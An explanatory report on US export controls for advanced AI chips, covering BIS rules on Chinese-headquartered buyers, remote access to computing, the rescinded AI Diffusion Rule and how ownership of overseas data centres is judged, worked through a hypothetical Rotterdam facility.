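# Export controls and foreign-owned AI data centres in allied countries

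## What do AI chip export controls cover, and who owns what in a data centre?

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The United States has applied them to the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips since October 2022, mainly to keep those chips from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of the rules, which make up the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

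BIS based its chip controls mainly on the country a chip was bound for. Data centres, which house large numbers of networked computers, complicate this approach because the people who own or use the computers can be in another country. The chips in a Dutch data centre may belong to a company headquartered in Shenzhen, or a Chinese customer may use them all day over the internet even though they have no Chinese owner.

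BIS has since extended the controls to address both situations. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or has a parent headquartered, in China or another excluded country, wherever the company itself is. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applies, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Since 19 November 2026, another rule has covered chips sent to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to such companies.

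### Five parties to one data centre

Suppose a data centre in Rotterdam holds 1,000 H100s, AI chips from the American company Nvidia that are a few years old but still well within the export controls. Five kinds of party have a stake in this invented data centre. The last column of the table shows where each party's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, has its head office.

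| Role | Who fills it | Registered in | Ultimate parent's head office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the building | A property company | Netherlands | Toronto, Canada |
| Owner of the chips | An equipment-leasing company | Ireland | Shenzhen, China |
| Operator | A company that runs the power, cooling, network and security | Netherlands | Tokyo, Japan |
| Tenant | A cloud company that rents the computing power | United Kingdom | Singapore |
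| Tenant's customers | A hospital group; an AI developer | France; Germany | Lyon, France; Beijing, China |

The arrangements in the table are all ordinary. Property funds own buildings, leasing companies own equipment, and cloud companies resell capacity they don't own. One large cloud company often fills the first four roles, which is simpler for everyone, including regulators. When the roles are split as they are here, "who owns the data centre?" has at least two good answers, and neither identifies anyone who uses the chips. The Beijing parent is the hardest to identify because its German subsidiary's only contract in the building is with the tenant, so the chip owner and the operator may never have heard of the parent.

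Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists questions that suppliers now have to work through: who the customer on the contract is, who ultimately benefits from the computing, where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and whether an intermediary stands between the two. These questions apply directly to Rotterdam.

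Export law defines its own roles for the companies in a transaction, and these fit data centres poorly. BIS distinguishes a purchaser, an intermediate consignee, an ultimate consignee (roughly, whoever finally receives the goods) and an end user. In Rotterdam, the Irish leasing company is the purchaser and the operator takes delivery. The end user could be the operator, the tenant or the AI developer, depending on what "use" means for a machine that one company runs and another logs in to. Much of the later argument over these rules stems from that ambiguity.

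### Exports, reexports and transfers

A licence is BIS's permission for a transaction that the EAR would otherwise prohibit. Officials review applications under a stated policy that often settles the outcome in advance, so a licence requirement can be close to a ban or mostly paperwork, depending on the buyer. *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), by A&O Shearman, another law firm, sets out the current policies for advanced chips. Officials apply a presumption of denial to most transactions involving China and the other countries under a US arms embargo. They review certain less powerful chips bound for China case by case, and apply a presumption of approval to some other destinations, including the United Arab Emirates.

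Three kinds of event can trigger the requirement.

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an *export* as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States. The definition also includes the release of technology or source code to a foreign person within the country, but for chips the shipment is what counts. Chips that stay in a data centre in Virginia have therefore not been exported, regardless of who uses them.

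A *reexport* is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another (BIS, *§ 734.14 Reexport*). If the Irish company sends some of its H100s from Rotterdam to a warehouse in Dubai, that is a reexport, and US law applies even though no American is involved.

BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines a *transfer (in-country)* as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. If the Irish company takes its chips away from one user in the Netherlands and gives them to another there, it has made a transfer and may need a US licence. The chips may not even have to move, because BIS stated in its November 2026 rule that a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one counts as a transfer, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

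Many of these requirements apply only if the person making the shipment has "knowledge" of some fact, for instance that the buyer's parent is in China. The EAR uses the word more broadly than everyday speech does, to include awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out. Suppose a server maker sells to the Irish leasing company. Nobody has told the server maker about the parent in Shenzhen, but the payment comes from a Shenzhen bank and the delivery instructions from a Shenzhen email address. The server maker very probably has "knowledge" of the parent under the EAR. Export lawyers call such warning signs red flags, and BIS expects a seller to clear them up before it ships.

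### How US law follows a chip abroad

BIS, an American agency, can have a say over a deal between an Irish company and a Dutch one because its rules apply to the chips involved. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the EAR, covers everything inside the United States and all US-origin items "wherever located". It also covers foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US content, generally 25% of the value, or 10% for a few destinations under the tightest restrictions. Some foreign-made goods with no American parts are covered too.

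That last group matters most here. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but factories in Taiwan make them, so an H100 can travel from Taiwan to Rotterdam without ever touching US soil. BIS reaches it through the *foreign direct product rule*. A "direct product" is the immediate product of using some technology or software, in the words of an earlier BIS text of the rule. For advanced chips the test has roughly three steps, which BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* lays out at length:

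1. *How the item came to be.* Either it is the direct product of listed technology or software that is itself under the EAR (chip-design software, say), or it came out of a plant that is a direct product of US technology or software. One "major component" of the plant is enough, meaning any equipment essential to production, testing equipment included.
2. *What the item is.* It has to fall in one of the advanced chip or computer categories described below.
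3. *Where the item is going.* In the 2024 version this step took in certain groups of countries, plus companies anywhere in the world with a parent in an embargoed country or Macau. BIS later widened it to every destination, and A&O Shearman reports that the November 2026 rule kept it that way.

A product made entirely outside the United States, with no US content, can fall under US export controls because the machine that made it was an American design, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. A foreign-made chip that is subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) remains subject to them after a foreign company builds it into a foreign server, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

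An H100 abroad can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. BIS stresses that "subject to the EAR" describes only its jurisdiction. Whether a deal needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its end user and its intended use. If the French hospital group bought twenty H100s of its own and put them in Rotterdam, the chips would be subject to the EAR, but the purchase would normally need no licence, because the Netherlands is not a restricted destination and neither the buyer nor its purpose raises a problem. If the Irish leasing company bought the same chips for the same address, the purchase would need a licence because of the company's link to Shenzhen.

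### Which chips, and how powerful

Every controlled item has a code on a list that BIS keeps. The two codes that matter for AI are 3A090, which covers advanced computing chips, and 4A090, which covers computers and other equipment that contain them. Several other entries, all ending in ".z", cover products, such as servers with strong encryption, that contain the same kind of chip but are listed elsewhere for another reason. For most purposes, "3A090 and 4A090" means "high-end AI chips and the servers built around them".

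BIS needed a single number to say how powerful a chip is, and it settled on *total processing performance*, or TPP. The formula is short:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip is working with. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to handle, and AI tolerates them surprisingly well. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

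1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

At 16 bits the H100 performs about half as many operations, so multiplying operations by bit length gives the same score. That is presumably why the formula includes bit length. Without it, a manufacturer could double a chip's score just by quoting its speed on shorter numbers. Chips do much of their work in "multiply-accumulate" steps, which combine a multiplication and an addition, and each step counts as two operations. The National Law Review (2026) gives the same 15,832 for the H100 and notes that the figures rest on the manufacturer's performance claims.

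Its TPP estimates for other chips are 20,919 for AMD's MI325X and about 36,000 for Nvidia's newer B200, so a rack of 72 B200s comes to roughly 2.6 million. When a rule concerns a whole facility, BIS adds up the TPP of its chips and calls the sum *aggregate TPP*. For Rotterdam that is 1,000 × 15,832, or about 15.8 million.

BIS also uses TPP to set legal limits. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it opened case-by-case review for some sales to China and set the ceiling at a TPP of 21,000, which is 81 points above the MI325X. The same rule also limits how fast a chip can move data in and out of its memory, because TPP takes no account of memory. The H100 and its successor, the H200, have the same TPP, but the H200 has more and faster memory and is better for a lot of AI work. Because TPP measures peak arithmetic, it is a fair guide to how much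 computing a data centre could do, but a rougher guide to how much it actually does.

### Which countries, and which companies

The EAR sort countries into lettered groups. *Country Group D:5* lists the countries under a US arms embargo: China, Russia, Iran and 19 others, by the National Law Review's count. The chip rules treat Hong Kong as part of China and add Macau by name, so the phrase "Macau or Country Group D:5" appears in almost every provision. Concern about data centres owned from these countries is mainly about China, the one that matters commercially.

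The *Entity List* names companies, institutes and other bodies that may not receive specified items without a licence, whichever country they are in, including allied ones. For most of its history, the list applied only to the named party and its branches, and not to subsidiaries that were legally separate companies, as *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (Tewarie, 2025) describes. BIS moved to close that gap in September 2025, then suspended the change until 10 January 2027. The Entity List is independent of Country Group D:5, so the Shenzhen parent in the Rotterdam example counts as Chinese for the chip rules whether or not it is listed.

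The EAR have no single list of allies, so this report uses "allied countries" to mean the closest equivalent, the 18 places that the Biden administration singled out for favourable treatment in a January 2025 rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips. BIS has since rescinded that rule. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) lists the 18: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The term refers to cooperation on chips and does not imply a defence pact. Ireland is militarily neutral, and the United States has no defence treaty with Taiwan.

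Singapore and Malaysia are not among the 18, because they are partners of the United States but not treaty allies. They still come up often because both became leading importers of advanced AI chips as the controls on China tightened, and much of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad is in that region. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the supplier files monthly reports and the recipient is American or has an American parent. Thailand is on this list even though it is a treaty ally.

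### Owning, controlling and renting

The Shenzhen company could have any of three relationships to the thousand chips, and the law treats each one differently.

The Shenzhen company owns the chips through an Irish leasing company, which holds title to them and in which it holds all the shares. The hospital group and the AI developer currently use the chips, and the Shenzhen company receives rent. As the owner, it can decide who gets the chips when the present contract runs out, or sell them, or keep them for itself.

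Now suppose it sells 60% of the Irish company to a few dozen European investors, each taking a small stake, and keeps 40% along with the right to appoint most of the directors. It is now a minority shareholder, but it still *controls* the chips. A test based only on owning at least half would miss this, while a test based on control would catch it but be much harder for a supplier in another country to apply. BIS's 2025 Entity List change uses a 50% ownership test, while its November 2026 rule has suppliers ask about "ownership or control", which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads as a broad view of what a parent is.

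The company could also sell the Irish business outright and rent all thousand chips from the tenant by the hour. It would then have no shares in the Irish business, no directors on its board and no hardware, and no chips would have been shipped to it. WilmerHale describes this sort of remote access as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre without receiving the chips, the software or the technology. Yet this is the first of the three arrangements in which the Shenzhen company is certain to get the computing, up to the full 15.8 million TPP, for as long as the contract lasts. It would lose the final say, because the tenant could refuse to renew and a government could order the tenant to stop.

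## When does US law follow the owner of a data centre instead of its location?

Until 17 November 2023, a Chinese company that couldn't import an H100 could have a subsidiary in Dublin order one instead. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that day, added a test of who the buyer is, which this report calls the *headquarters rule*. Under this rule, the Shenzhen company in the Rotterdam example needs a licence to buy H100s through its Irish subsidiary.

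The rule applies to any company with its head office in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, and to any company whose ultimate parent has its head office in one of those places (a *covered parent*). Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) gives the example of a cloud provider headquartered in China but located in another country. How much ownership makes a company a parent is a separate and difficult question.

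BIS put the rule in § 744.23 of the EAR, which affects when a supplier is liable. Part 744 controls exports based on who will use an item and for what purpose, and under § 744.23 a supplier is liable only if it had "knowledge" of the buyer's headquarters or parent. Part 742 controls exports of particular items to particular countries. Its chip controls impose *strict liability*, which means that a supplier that ships without a required licence has broken the law even if it did not know it needed one.

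### How the rule got lost

In January 2025, a few days before the Biden administration left office, BIS published a much larger rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send the most powerful chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for buyers the administration trusted.

A worldwide requirement covers Chinese-owned companies abroad, so BIS no longer needed a separate headquarters test for the chips subject to it. BIS removed those chips from § 744.23 and put the requirement in § 742.6. The chip codes 3A090 and 4A090 each have an ".a" part for the most powerful products and a ".b" part for weaker ones. BIS moved only the ".a" part, which includes the H100 and the B200.

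Suppliers were due to start complying with the Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, tell its enforcement officials to ignore it in the meantime, and issue a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* reports that BIS's reasons included the burden on industry and ill feeling among trading partners in the rule's second tier.

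The replacement took eighteen months, and in the meantime the Diffusion Rule stayed on the books. In the summer of 2025, a supplier with an order for B200 chips from a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia would have looked for the headquarters rule in § 744.23 and found that the section now covered only weaker chips. Section 742.6 imposed a worldwide licence requirement, but BIS had promised not to enforce it. The supplier could reasonably have concluded that it didn't need a licence.

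There was also a good case for the opposite conclusion. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* treats the May 2025 announcement as effectively restoring the 2023 version of the control. That result is also more sensible, because otherwise a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia would have needed a licence for a weaker chip but not for a B200.

BIS did little to clarify this at the time. Alongside the announcement, it published a policy statement on selling chips to anyone who would use them to train AI models for companies headquartered in China. According to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, the statement warned that such sales might need a licence if the supplier knew that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Readers could easily have concluded that ordinary commercial sales were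 fine.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the May 2025 press release was a "rule" that BIS should have submitted to Congress. On 12 May 2026 the GAO decided that the promise not to enforce was a rule, so it could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it. Pillsbury explains that the decision did not cover the planned rescission because BIS hadn't yet taken the formal steps to carry it out. The GAO can't make BIS enforce anything, though, and Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, thought the decision mostly added to the confusion.

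### The guidance of 31 May 2026

In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS said that Chinese-owned companies abroad needed a licence for these items and always had. BIS had promised not to enforce the requirements added by the Diffusion Rule, but it reasoned that this promise did not cover the headquarters requirement, which was older than the rule.

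BIS based the requirement for the most powerful chips on § 742.6, where the Diffusion Rule had moved it, instead of returning it to § 744.23. Hogan Lovells pointed out that this made suppliers strictly liable. Suppose a buyer in Dublin had shown a server maker a forged chart naming a Norwegian family as its ultimate owner, when its real parent was in Shenzhen. The server maker could have argued under the 2023 wording that it had no "knowledge" of the real parent, but that argument no longer helped it under the 2026 guidance.

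BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rescission removed the worldwide requirement in § 742.6, the exceptions for trusted buyers and the controls on AI model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Section 742.6 now contains only a list of destinations. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries on the list, up from about 40 before November.

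For everywhere else, the headquarters rule is back in § 744.23(a)(3), which Holland & Knight cite in describing the current rules. A supplier's knowledge therefore presumably matters again for a sale to France. In three years, the rule for the most powerful chips has moved to another section and back, and the standard of liability appears to have changed each time.

The headquarters rule covers chips "for an entity" with a covered parent. In the same document, BIS said this phrase has always included a company that buys the chips, directly or indirectly, for somebody else to receive. Many companies had taken it to mean only the company that receives or runs them. Under BIS's reading, if the Shenzhen company paid for the Rotterdam chips and an unrelated Dutch company took delivery, the supplier would still need a licence.

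BIS also claims that the phrase has always covered a company that rents more than half of a data centre's computing power. This surprised much of the industry. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing, and treats the claim as a retroactive ban. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable". The claim about buyers is easier to defend, because "for" naturally describes the person who is paying.

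### What Chinese-owned companies bought in the meantime

More than a year passed between the May 2025 announcement and the guidance, and nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that Chinese-owned subsidiaries bought in that time. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) relays a *South China Morning Post* report that some Chinese AI companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The figure in circulation is one source's estimate that the total was probably in the hundreds of thousands.

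That number is one unnamed person's estimate, and it isn't clear what the person was counting. The figure is hundreds of thousands of chips in the Tom's Hardware headline but hundreds of thousands of servers in the article, and a typical AI server holds eight chips. Even the low end, a hundred thousand H100s, would come to about 1.6 billion TPP, a hundred times as much as the Rotterdam data centre.

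Tom's Hardware also suggests that such purchases could explain a 366% rise in shipments of AI chips to Malaysia. Another possible explanation is that data centres with no Chinese owner were buying chips to rent to Chinese customers, which many companies then believed was lawful. Import figures don't separate the two. It seems likely that some Chinese-owned subsidiaries bought advanced chips without a licence, but this evidence doesn't show whether they bought ten thousand or several hundred thousand.

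The BIS guidance allows "bona fide" operators of data centres whose activities are otherwise consistent with the EAR to continue using, storing, servicing and disposing of the chips they have "until further notice". They needed this allowance because General Prohibition Ten forbids people to use, store, service or otherwise deal in an item that they know was supplied in violation of the rules. Without the allowance, a Dutch technician who replaced a fan in one of the servers might have committed an offence. Hogan Lovells read the allowance as a sign that BIS would not treat such work as a violation.

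Rosenbaum and Levitt note that BIS did not define "bona fide operators". The term surely covers the Japanese-owned operator in Rotterdam, which only looks after someone else's machines. It is less clear whether it covers a Chinese-owned subsidiary that bought the chips for itself, believing it was allowed to. The allowance also doesn't protect the supplier that sold the chips. BIS only referred readers to its procedure for *voluntary self-disclosure*, in which a company reports its own violation in the hope of a lighter penalty.

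Some operators may not be able to rely on the allowance for much longer. In November 2026, BIS gave data centres 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they already supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with a covered parent. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions". Read literally, the deadline would apply to a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia that works only for its parent.

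### The broader test that disappeared

The headquarters rule depends on a list of adversary countries, but the Diffusion Rule also had a test based on a list of friendly countries.

The main exception to the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement was for companies located in the 18 listed allied countries described earlier. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), which reproduces the rule's text, shows that a company located there still could not use the exception if its head office, or its ultimate parent's head office, was outside the list. A data centre company in Marseille with a parent in Abu Dhabi would not have qualified, although the United Arab Emirates has never been in Country Group D:5.

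Despite failing it, the Marseille company could still have bought some chips under another exception, which allowed each buyer up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about ten racks of B200s. Beyond that, it would generally have needed a licence, while a French-owned competitor in the same city would not.

Buyers that qualified had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips on, without BIS's permission, to any company with a parent outside the list. They also promised not to rent the chips to such a company for training the most advanced AI models. The "ultimate consignee" had to sign, and for this exception BIS defined that as the company that owned the chips. This would have settled which of the companies in Rotterdam was the ultimate consignee.

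None of this ever applied in practice, and BIS removed it all in November 2026. US law now treats a data centre in Marseille the same way whether its parent is in Abu Dhabi, Mumbai or Toronto. Critics of the Diffusion Rule would say this is right, since an investor from a friendly country is not a security threat merely because the country isn't on a list. But a test based on adversaries catches only companies whose ultimate parent is openly from an adversary country, such as China or Russia. A Chinese company that wants chips has an obvious reason to put a parent from another country above its subsidiary, or to appear to. Many of those substitute parents would also have failed the Diffusion Rule's test.

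### The same rack, six buyers

Suppose a supplier ships a rack of 72 B200s, about 2.6 million TPP, in December 2026. The buyer is a locally registered company that will use the rack itself, and neither it nor its parent is on the Entity List. The table shows whether the supplier needs a licence.

| Destination | Buyer's ultimate parent | Licence needed? | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | United States | No | France is not on the § 742.6 list, and there is no covered parent |
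| France | United Arab Emirates | No | As above: the Emirates are not in Country Group D:5 |
| France | China | Yes | § 744.23(a)(3), the headquarters rule |
| Malaysia | United States | No, if the supplier files monthly reports | Exclusion from § 742.6, with reports under § 743.10 |
| Malaysia | United Arab Emirates | Yes | § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A)(1), because of the destination |
| Malaysia | China | Yes | § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A)(1) because of the destination, and § 744.23(a)(3) because of the parent |

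All six answers assume that the data centre isn't renting out much computing power to Chinese companies. The supplier needs a licence under the new § 744.24 if it knows that the data centre provides more than 12 million TPP (fewer than five of these racks) to companies with a covered parent. This applies regardless of who owns the data centre or which country it is in.

The nationality of a data centre's parent company can create a licence requirement or remove one. In France, a data centre needs a licence only if its parent is covered. A Chinese-owned buyer of B200s there would probably be refused one, because the chip is well above the performance ceiling for case-by-case review and so faces the presumption of denial that A&O Shearman describes. In Malaysia, every data centre needs a licence unless its parent is American. A Japanese-owned data centre there needs a licence just as an Emirati-owned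 one does, although Japan is among the 18 allies.

The rules for France and Malaysia also differ when a supplier misidentifies the buyer's parent company. A supplier that ships to France in the honest and reasonable belief that the buyer is Swiss-owned has a defence under § 744.23 if the parent turns out to be in Shenzhen. A supplier that ships to Malaysia wrongly believing that the buyer is American-owned has probably broken § 742.6, even if the mistake was honest and reasonable. That follows from Hogan Lovells' point about strict liability, though BIS has not yet said how it will treat honest mistakes about the American exclusion.

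US law is less strict with an Emirati-owned company in Marseille than in the Emirates. In July 2026, BIS moved the Emirates into Country Group A:5, which it generally reserves for close allies and partners, according to National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026). But most buyers in the Emirates still need a licence for advanced chips, and BIS decides company by company who is exempt. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists the initial exemptions, which include government agencies (but not state-owned corporations), eight American technology companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Emirati AI company G42 with its subsidiary Core42. G42 and Core42 have 270 days to become "U.S. companies". If they don't, they must ask BIS to approve them individually.

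### Chinese-owned companies inside the United States

None of these provisions applies to a sale within the United States. Suppose the Shenzhen company's Delaware subsidiary buys the same rack from a distributor in Texas and installs it in Virginia. The sale is not an export, a reexport or a transfer (in-country), because the chips never leave the United States. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS described the headquarters requirement as applying to "all destinations outside the United States". The distributor needs no export licence, even if it knows who the parent is.

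BIS wrote its rules on rented computing power for overseas data centres, so they don't cover foreign-owned data centres in the United States. A Shenzhen company therefore needs an export licence to put a rack of B200s in Rotterdam, and will almost certainly not get it, but it needs no export licence to put the same rack in Virginia, even though the ultimate owner is the same.

It makes some sense for export controls to be looser for data centres inside the United States than for those abroad. The US government can get a search warrant for a building in Virginia, or a court order against the company that runs it, much more easily than it can in the Netherlands, and export controls are meant to govern exports. But if the concern is that a Chinese company will use the chips to train a powerful AI model, a model trained in Virginia would be just as powerful as one trained in the Netherlands.

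Once the Delaware company ships the rack abroad, it becomes an exporter like any other, and the answer depends on where the rack goes and for whom:

- *To the parent in Shenzhen.* It needs a licence under § 742.6, because China is a restricted destination.
- *To a sister company in France.* It needs a licence under the headquarters rule, because the two companies have the same covered parent.
- *To an unrelated French hospital group.* It normally needs no licence. The headquarters rule concerns the company that the chips are for, and a Chinese-owned seller does not by itself trigger it.
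- *To an unrelated Malaysian company.* It has needed a licence under § 742.6 since 19 November 2026. Before then it normally didn't.

In a fifth case, the Delaware company ships the rack to its own data centre in Malaysia. BIS's exclusion for American companies covers those with either their headquarters or their ultimate parent in the United States. If the Delaware company has its head office in California, it seems to meet the first condition, even though its parent is in Shenzhen. It would still need a licence, but only because the headquarters rule applies separately. If BIS dropped that rule, or overlooked it again, the exclusion could allow this shipment without a licence.

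The Texas distributor's one remaining duty comes from General Prohibition Ten, which also applies to domestic sales. The distributor may not sell the rack if it has "knowledge", in the EAR's broad sense, that the buyer is about to export it illegally. If the Delaware company has no data centre and asks for Malaysian power plugs, the distributor should probably investigate further. If the buyer has a real building in Virginia and a plausible story, the distributor has little evidence of a planned illegal export. BIS may have even less, because a domestic sale requires neither a licence application nor an export filing.

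## What counts as a parent company, and how much ownership is enough?

In the examples so far, the buyer's ultimate parent was plainly American, Emirati or Chinese, but real companies can be harder to place. Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, is registered in the Cayman Islands. Its shares trade in Hong Kong, and its largest shareholder, the Dutch investment company Prosus, owns a little under a quarter of them. But its head office is in Shenzhen, which is enough to trigger the headquarters rule, so a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to Tencent anywhere outside the United States.

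BIS presumably chose headquarters because they are hard to fake. Anyone can register a Cayman company in a few days, and shares change hands often, but moving the people who run a business is slow and expensive. However, the rule depends on the terms "headquartered in" and "ultimate parent", which BIS used in its May 2026 guidance without defining them. BIS's June follow-up, *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), contains only one question, about which products the guidance covers. Suppliers therefore have to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

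### Where is a company headquartered?

The most useful American precedent is probably *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), in which the Supreme Court decided how to determine a company's principal place of business, which affects whether a federal court can hear a lawsuit. It chose the company's "nerve center", the place where senior officers direct and coordinate its activities. That is normally the headquarters, but an office where the board merely holds its meetings doesn't count. The decision doesn't bind BIS when it interprets its own rules, though it would be odd for BIS to mean something very different.

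Under this approach, a Cayman holding company whose executives work in Shenzhen is headquartered in China. Its Cayman address probably belongs to a law firm, and nobody runs the holding company from there.

Suppose the founders and senior managers move to Singapore and actually run the group from there, leaving 900 of their 1,000 engineers in Shenzhen. The Shenzhen subsidiary is still headquartered in China, so a supplier needs a licence to sell it chips. But the group's ultimate parent is now headquartered in Singapore, and a sister company in Rotterdam may no longer have a covered parent. The result could be the same even if the Shenzhen subsidiary owned the Rotterdam company, because the rule refers only to the buyer and its ultimate parent, and the Shenzhen subsidiary would be neither. BIS could investigate whether the managers in Singapore actually make the decisions. If they do, the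 present wording doesn't seem to cover the Rotterdam company.

The chip rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as BIS's *FAQs for Advanced Computing Rule* confirms, so a parent with its head office there is a covered parent. A Hong Kong stock listing is much weaker evidence, because it shows only where the shares trade. Prada, for example, is listed in Hong Kong but run from Milan, so a supplier could safely treat it as Italian.

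### Which company is the ultimate parent?

If each company in a chain owns all of the next one, the ultimate parent is obvious. Otherwise, someone has to decide how strong the link between two companies must be for one to count as the other's parent. Accountants face this question when they decide which companies' accounts to combine. International accounting standards define a parent as a company that *controls* another, usually, but not always, by holding most of the votes. A stricter reading would require most of the votes. Nothing in BIS's guidance favours either reading, and the choice affects which company, if any, counts as the parent in several common ownership structures.

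Many companies have no majority owner. If nobody holds more than a few per cent, the company is its own ultimate parent, and only the location of its own head office matters. A large minority stake is harder to classify. In an earlier version of the Rotterdam example, the Shenzhen company sold 60% of the Irish leasing company to a few dozen small investors but kept the right to appoint most of the directors. The Shenzhen company is still the parent under the accountants' definition, so a supplier needs a licence. If "parent" means a majority shareholder, the Irish company has no parent and the supplier doesn't need a licence.

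In a joint venture, two companies may each hold 50% and have to agree on every important decision. An accountant would say that neither controls the venture alone, so neither is its parent. BIS's wording leaves some room to treat both as parents. In its answers to questions about the original rule, BIS (2023) referred to companies with "an ultimate parent" in Macau or Country Group D:5, and BIS (2024) used the same phrase in a later correction. "An" could mean that a company can have more than one. But the May 2026 guidance uses both "an ultimate parent company" and "whose ultimate parent company", so the drafters may not have been thinking about joint ventures. A cautious supplier would assume that a half-Chinese venture needs a licence.

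A company can also control a business by contract without owning any of it. Chinese law limits foreign investment in some industries, including many internet services. To raise money abroad anyway, founders often set up a *variable interest entity* (VIE). A Cayman company sells shares to foreign investors, while the founders keep the shares of the Chinese business that holds the licences. Contracts give the Cayman company the business's profits and the power to direct it. The Cayman company includes the whole business in its accounts, even though it owns 0% of the shares.

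A typical variable interest entity (VIE) makes little difference to chip controls, since its managers and business are in China. But the same kind of contracts could give a Chinese company control of a business abroad. A Dutch citizen could hold all the shares of a data centre company in Rotterdam and sign away its profits and decisions to a company in Shenzhen. Any test based on shares would treat the data centre as Dutch. The headquarters rule would cover it only if a contract can make one company the parent of another.

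An individual owner raises a different difficulty. Suppose a businesswoman in Shanghai owns the Rotterdam company directly and hires Dutch managers who run it from Amsterdam. The company is headquartered in the Netherlands. Its owner isn't a company and has no headquarters, so the Rotterdam company seems not to have an "ultimate parent company" in China.

BIS seems to have had some of these structures in mind in November 2026. Its rule on rented computing uses the same two terms for the licence requirement, but BIS expects suppliers to obtain broader information about a data centre's customers. Suppliers must check whether any person based in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. National Law Review quotes BIS as saying this was to keep companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". A "person" in the EAR can be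 an individual, so the checks should reveal the businesswoman in Shanghai. They should also reveal a Chinese company that controls a customer with 40% of its shares. The supplier must then work out whether either customer has an ultimate parent in China, a question BIS left open.

### The Affiliates Rule's 50% line

The Affiliates Rule (BIS, Federal Register, 2025) avoids most of these questions by setting a numerical ownership threshold. It applies mainly to owners on the Entity List, not to Chinese companies in general.

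Under the older "legally distinct" standard, Entity List restrictions did not apply to a listed company's separate subsidiaries, and could also leave out a branch in another country. BIS gives the example of a listed Chinese company with a sales office in Malaysia. The restrictions did not cover the office unless BIS had listed it too or there was information that the goods were meant for the listed company. BIS worried that listed companies could keep creating new companies to buy for them, and it had to publish a new rule each time it wanted to add one to the list.

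The Affiliates Rule automatically extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties hold 50% or more, directly or indirectly. It also covers owners on BIS's separate list of military end users and some of those under US Treasury sanctions. Stakes are added together even if the owners are unrelated. Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions and ownership, gives the example of two companies on different lists that each hold 25%, which adds up to 50%.

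BIS gives an example with four companies. A and B are on the Entity List, and C and D are not. A owns 35% of C, B owns another 15% of C, and C owns 50% of D.

- *Company C:* 35% + 15% = 50%, so the rule covers it.
- *Company D:* C is now a restricted company in its own right, so its whole 50% stake counts, and the rule covers D as well.

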